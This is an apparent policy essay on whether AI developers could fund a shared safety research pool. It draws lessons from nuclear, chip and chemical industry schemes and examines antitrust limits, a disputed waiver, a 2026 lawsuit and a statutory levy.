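Their shared reputation gave nuclear operators a reason to make one another's plants safer, but also a reason to keep failings quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. King and Lenox saw a similar danger in the chemical industry, where a trade association could protect its members by improving their image instead of reducing their pollution. AI developers that shared a reputation might also prefer a pool that published little about their mistakes.

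After the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, grades them and spreads good practices. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. An older count in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives 27 members, far fewer than the number of reactors, because one company often runs several.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh private reviews and the personal involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority, fines or public embarrassment. Shame probably works better among 27 companies whose leaders know one another. But the reviews also have practical consequences, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in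 setting premiums.

INPO can also tell the federal regulator what it has found. King and Lenox count two occasions when it did so, and the regulator ordered a shutdown after one of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a case in which a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs because of such a disclosure. Operators that ignore their peers therefore have reason to fear action by the regulator.

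American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't account for all of that improvement, because federal regulation also became stricter and operators gained decades of experience. Every operator has joined INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO itself credits the utilities' teams with most of the improvement.

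INPO's universal membership may not last. Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (April 2026) that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. The newsletter writer Jack Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't welcome new competitors, much as Cohere has accused the leading AI laboratories of forming a cartel. Devanney also complains that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, which averaged about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.

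An established nuclear utility that joins the industry's pool gets protection from another accident like Three Mile Island at a low price. A start-up with no running reactors has less business to lose in such an accident and more reason to worry about inspectors who answer to its competitors. New AI companies could feel the same way about an authority founded by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Few members, a shared threat or an outside enforcer?

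| Scheme | Members | What each owed | How members fell short | What held them to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 14 at first | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million | Three left | Useful research and two years' notice | Payments rose after the subsidy ended, while members' own research probably fell |
| Responsible Care | About 180 | Compliance with codes | Many joined without improving faster than others | Gentle pressure, then certification | No measurable benefit for emissions or accidents |
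| Price-Anderson premiums | Operators of 95 reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor | No accident since 1979 to test it | Federal law | Unknown |
| INPO | 27 in an older count | Dues and openness to inspection | Some ran their plants badly | Peers, an insurer and a regulator | Reactors ran much more of the time |

The two schemes that seem to have worked, SEMATECH and INPO, had far fewer members than Responsible Care. This fits the idea that small groups can more easily notice and discourage defection. But Responsible Care also had vaguer obligations and no real penalties, so it might have failed just as badly with 14 members.

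All three industries faced a shared threat, so the presence of one doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed. Bhopal killed thousands of people and Three Mile Island did much less harm, yet nuclear operators reformed more thoroughly than chemical companies. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. A threat may therefore persuade companies to sign up to a code without making them follow it.

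An outside enforcer helps explain INPO's record, but SEMATECH's members kept paying after the government stopped contributing. Responsible Care brought in outsiders who could withhold a certificate but, unlike the nuclear regulator, could not shut a plant. King and Lenox suggested in their 2000 article that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. The later certification studies suggest that inspection without serious penalties is not enough.

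How much a member would lose by falling short may matter more than who enforces the rules. A chipmaker that left SEMATECH lost early access to equipment and its say over the research, and a nuclear operator that left INPO would lose its insurance, but a chemical company that ignored the industry's code lost almost nothing. The AI Safety Fund is closer to the chemical case, since it has no published penalty and its findings are available to companies that never paid.

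Four schemes are too few for a general conclusion, especially since INPO had a small membership, a shared threat and an outside enforcer all at once. All four are also well known and American, and economists rarely study pools that collapse within a year or two, so these cases may make cooperation look easier than it is. The studies measured research budgets, emissions, accidents and running time, but not how often a member paid 95% of what it owed.

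The AI industry has few leading companies, like the nuclear and chip industries, but it hasn't had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. It is also much more competitive than nuclear power was. King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, so an operator risked little by spending more on safety. The chipmakers competed hard, but all except the smallest members gave SEMATECH at most 1% of their chip sales, and its research made members' factories more efficient. None of these schemes required companies to hand over the machines they needed to keep up with their rivals, as a large compute pool might.

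## Who may lawfully enforce such a scheme?

Three years before American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, Congress passed a law that made joint research between competitors less risky. It did not let competitors agree to produce less, or give them a general right to punish one another. AI developers would face the same limits today. Some of the fines, deposits and exclusions that would deter defection might therefore be illegal or unenforceable in court.

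### Condemned outright or weighed for its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They condemn price fixing, market division and bare agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

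A safety motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 1978 case in which members of an engineering society had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. A pool would do better to argue that its research improves members' products, or saves six companies from each paying for the same test.

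| What members do | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fund joint research | Weighed | Swapping prices or product plans along the way |
| Pay common dues | Probably weighed | Agreeing to pass the dues on to customers |
| Cap everyone's computing power | May be condemned outright | Limits on commercial training |
| Fine members that default | Depends on the promise behind the fine | Fines much larger than the loss |
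| Exclude non-members | Depends on how badly rivals need what they can't get | Control of something rivals can't replace |

Dues based on sales need more care than a flat fee. If every developer owes 1% of its AI revenue, each sale costs the developer making it a little more, which gives all of them a reason to raise prices. Agreeing to add a 1% "safety surcharge" to customers' bills would be much worse, because the developers would be fixing part of the price.

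A compute pledge can also look like a cap. If every company pledges 1% of its chips, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to withhold 1% of the industry's capacity. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A pool is safer if it specifies what each member gives and leaves that member free to buy as many more chips as it likes.

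Whether members may punish a defector depends largely on what the defector promised. Courts allow some otherwise unlawful restraints, known as ancillary restraints, when they are subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. A fine for missing dues to a research fund could qualify, but not one for exceeding an unlawful cap. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and consequences for defectors all help prove that an agreement exists, so enforcing a cap would also create evidence of the agreement.

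In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a guild of dress designers that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of members' designs. The guild audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and imposed heavy fines. Those fines enforced a boycott, so the case doesn't rule out fines for unpaid research dues, but it is an unfavorable precedent for competitors that want to judge one another's compliance.

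Contract law limits fines too. American courts generally won't enforce a sum fixed in a contract if it is out of proportion to the loss the parties expected or suffered. The $239 million fine needed to deter a well-hidden 5% shortfall in the sixty-member pool is 18 times what the shortfall costs the other members, so a court would probably strike it down. Taking a $95.5 million deposit over the same shortfall would have a similar problem. But if the pool catches half of these shortfalls, a fine of $9.7 million is enough, even allowing for some mistaken fines, and the pool could plausibly defend that amount as compensation.

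Excluding companies raises the risk of an illegal group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn an office-supply cooperative for expelling a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something retailers needed to compete. A developer barred from a pool's cluster can usually rent chips elsewhere, so a court would probably treat that exclusion the same way. Denying a developer a safety certificate that all its customers demanded would be harder to defend.

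### What the research act protects

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and later extended it to joint production. Under the current version, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by its effects instead of condemning it outright. A successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual three times that amount, and a defendant may recover its legal fees in some cases.

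To get the lower damages, members must, within 90 days of signing, tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what they plan to do. The lower damages apply only to what they disclose.

According to Felstead, the act's definition of a joint venture covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research results, so a fund or shared cluster for safety research could probably qualify too. The definition excludes agreements to restrict output, as well as exchanges of cost and price information that the research doesn't reasonably require. The second exclusion complicates audits, so a pool that values chips at what customers paid should have an outside auditor review those prices and give the members only the result.

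Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys ways to reduce the uncertainty that remains. Besides output restrictions, the analysis considers price fixing, market division and exchanges of sensitive information. Felstead's later article summarises the proposals:

- Congress could amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review.
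- It could exempt exchanges of AI safety information, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could reissue their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan.

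A pool that only funds research could operate without any change in the law, and the last option would probably suit it best. The first option matters mainly for caps and pauses. New guidelines might help less than expected, because the old ones generally offered a safe zone only to collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that a think tank has proposed 25% for research collaborations. The leading developers' combined share would be far above either figure, and a pool without them would have little money.

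### The dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

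Amodei and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may not have disagreed much. Lehane said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that those talks needed no waiver, Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Talking about safety tests is much less legally risky than agreeing on how fast to develop models, which Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate.

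On 18 September four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

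SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and take its part to arbitration, but the judge refused to let it separate, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* reported on 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would have been illegal. The plaintiffs' theory would also fit a research pool less well than a slowdown, since a pool produces something members can use to improve their products.

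Federal officials showed little enthusiasm for a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering whether to extend its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to AI.

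Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that officials' assurances don't stop private plaintiffs from suing. States can also sue, and eleven state attorneys general and their counterpart in the District of Columbia opposed industry-specific exceptions in comments on the planned federal guidelines, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

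The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation to any exemption, saying the major developers had shown that their incentives didn't lead them to protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

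Congress may still pass a limited measure, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. It has reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. The measure would make sharing a warning much safer legally, but as reported it doesn't cover collecting dues or punishing a company that fails to pay.

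The White House Accord could be read as another kind of waiver, since the president approved a document in which competitors promise to meet regularly and set common standards. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His approval probably makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings less likely. But he can't repeal the Sherman Act, and because the Accord is voluntary, signatories can't claim that the law required them to cooperate.

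The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1940. Oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline in the 1930s to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved. The Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. In December 2025, the Justice Department argued that government recognition of a private accreditor doesn't shield its standards from antitrust law, according to Wiley Rein's *DOJ Statements Highlight Antitrust Risks For Trade Associations And Accreditation Bodies* (2026).

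### Could a pool shut out rivals?

Ferguson's suspicion has a reasonable basis. As AI Central points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can pass it. The founders of a pool could require tests that their own systems already pass, or set flat dues that a start-up can't afford. They could also use audits to learn about a rival's plans. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

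The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that collaboration in AI can increase competition. It says regulators should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A start-up that can download a free test for dangerous capabilities doesn't have to develop one, so a pool that publishes its findings may make it easier for start-ups to compete with its members.

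That reply is weaker if members keep the benefits for themselves. To deter a member from defaulting completely, the sixty-member pool must be able to exclude it from about 36% of the benefits, and the same exclusion could hurt a start-up that never joined. The pool could reduce this conflict by admitting any developer on the same terms, charging dues in proportion to size, and excluding only companies that joined and then failed to pay. An outside body could judge defaults, so that no company decided whether its rival kept access.

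### A levy set by law

A government can collect the money instead. American farmers already pay compulsory levies, known as checkoffs, for research and promotion. Under a 1985 law, cattle producers pay $1 for each animal they sell. The buyer usually deducts the dollar from the payment and passes it on. A board of producers and importers, appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture, helps decide how to spend the money. The government can penalise anyone who doesn't pay.

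Cotton growers could once free-ride legally by paying the levy and then asking for a refund. Congress voted in 1990 to end the refunds, subject to a vote by growers, and to charge importers as well. The growers approved the change the following year.

An AI levy would need its own law, but the companies could lobby for one together, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. Once the law passed, paying the levy wouldn't be a conspiracy. Felstead makes the same point about a legal duty to pause development. The penalties would come from the statute, so the contract rule against excessive fines wouldn't apply, though constitutional limits would.

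Soybean farmers pay 0.5% of the price of their crop. A levy at that rate on Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $85 million, or $340 million over a year. Three companies of that size could supply the $1 billion pool. Google and the government would still have to agree on how much of Google's revenue to count.

A levy solves the problem of companies staying out. In the sixty-member example, even the 37 developers that would have stayed outside a voluntary coalition each net more, $170 million a year instead of $103.5 million.

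A cash levy also avoids arguments about companies contributing old chips or off-peak hours, since the government could buy whatever computing power researchers needed. But a company could still cut its own safety research by the amount it paid.

A levy's legality could depend on what it pays for. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a levy on mushroom producers that mainly funded advertising, because it forced them to pay for speech they disagreed with. Four years later the Court upheld a levy on beef producers, ruling that the advertising it funded was the government's own speech. A levy for technical research should be easier to defend than one for a campaign about the dangers of AI.

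A private body could also enforce the scheme if the law gave it the power to do so. FINRA, the model for the companies' planned standards body, can discipline brokerage firms because federal law requires most of them to belong. A government agency reviews its rules and penalties. Without similar legal backing, the AI body would have to rely on contracts, which companies could refuse to sign.

American law would still not reach every developer. Customs officers can collect the cotton levy at the border, and the government could charge a foreign company on its sales to American customers. But a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model for free may have no American sales to charge. If twenty of the sixty developers were beyond the law's reach, each of the other forty would pay $100 million and receive research worth $180 million, a net gain of $80 million. The twenty would receive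 the same research without paying.
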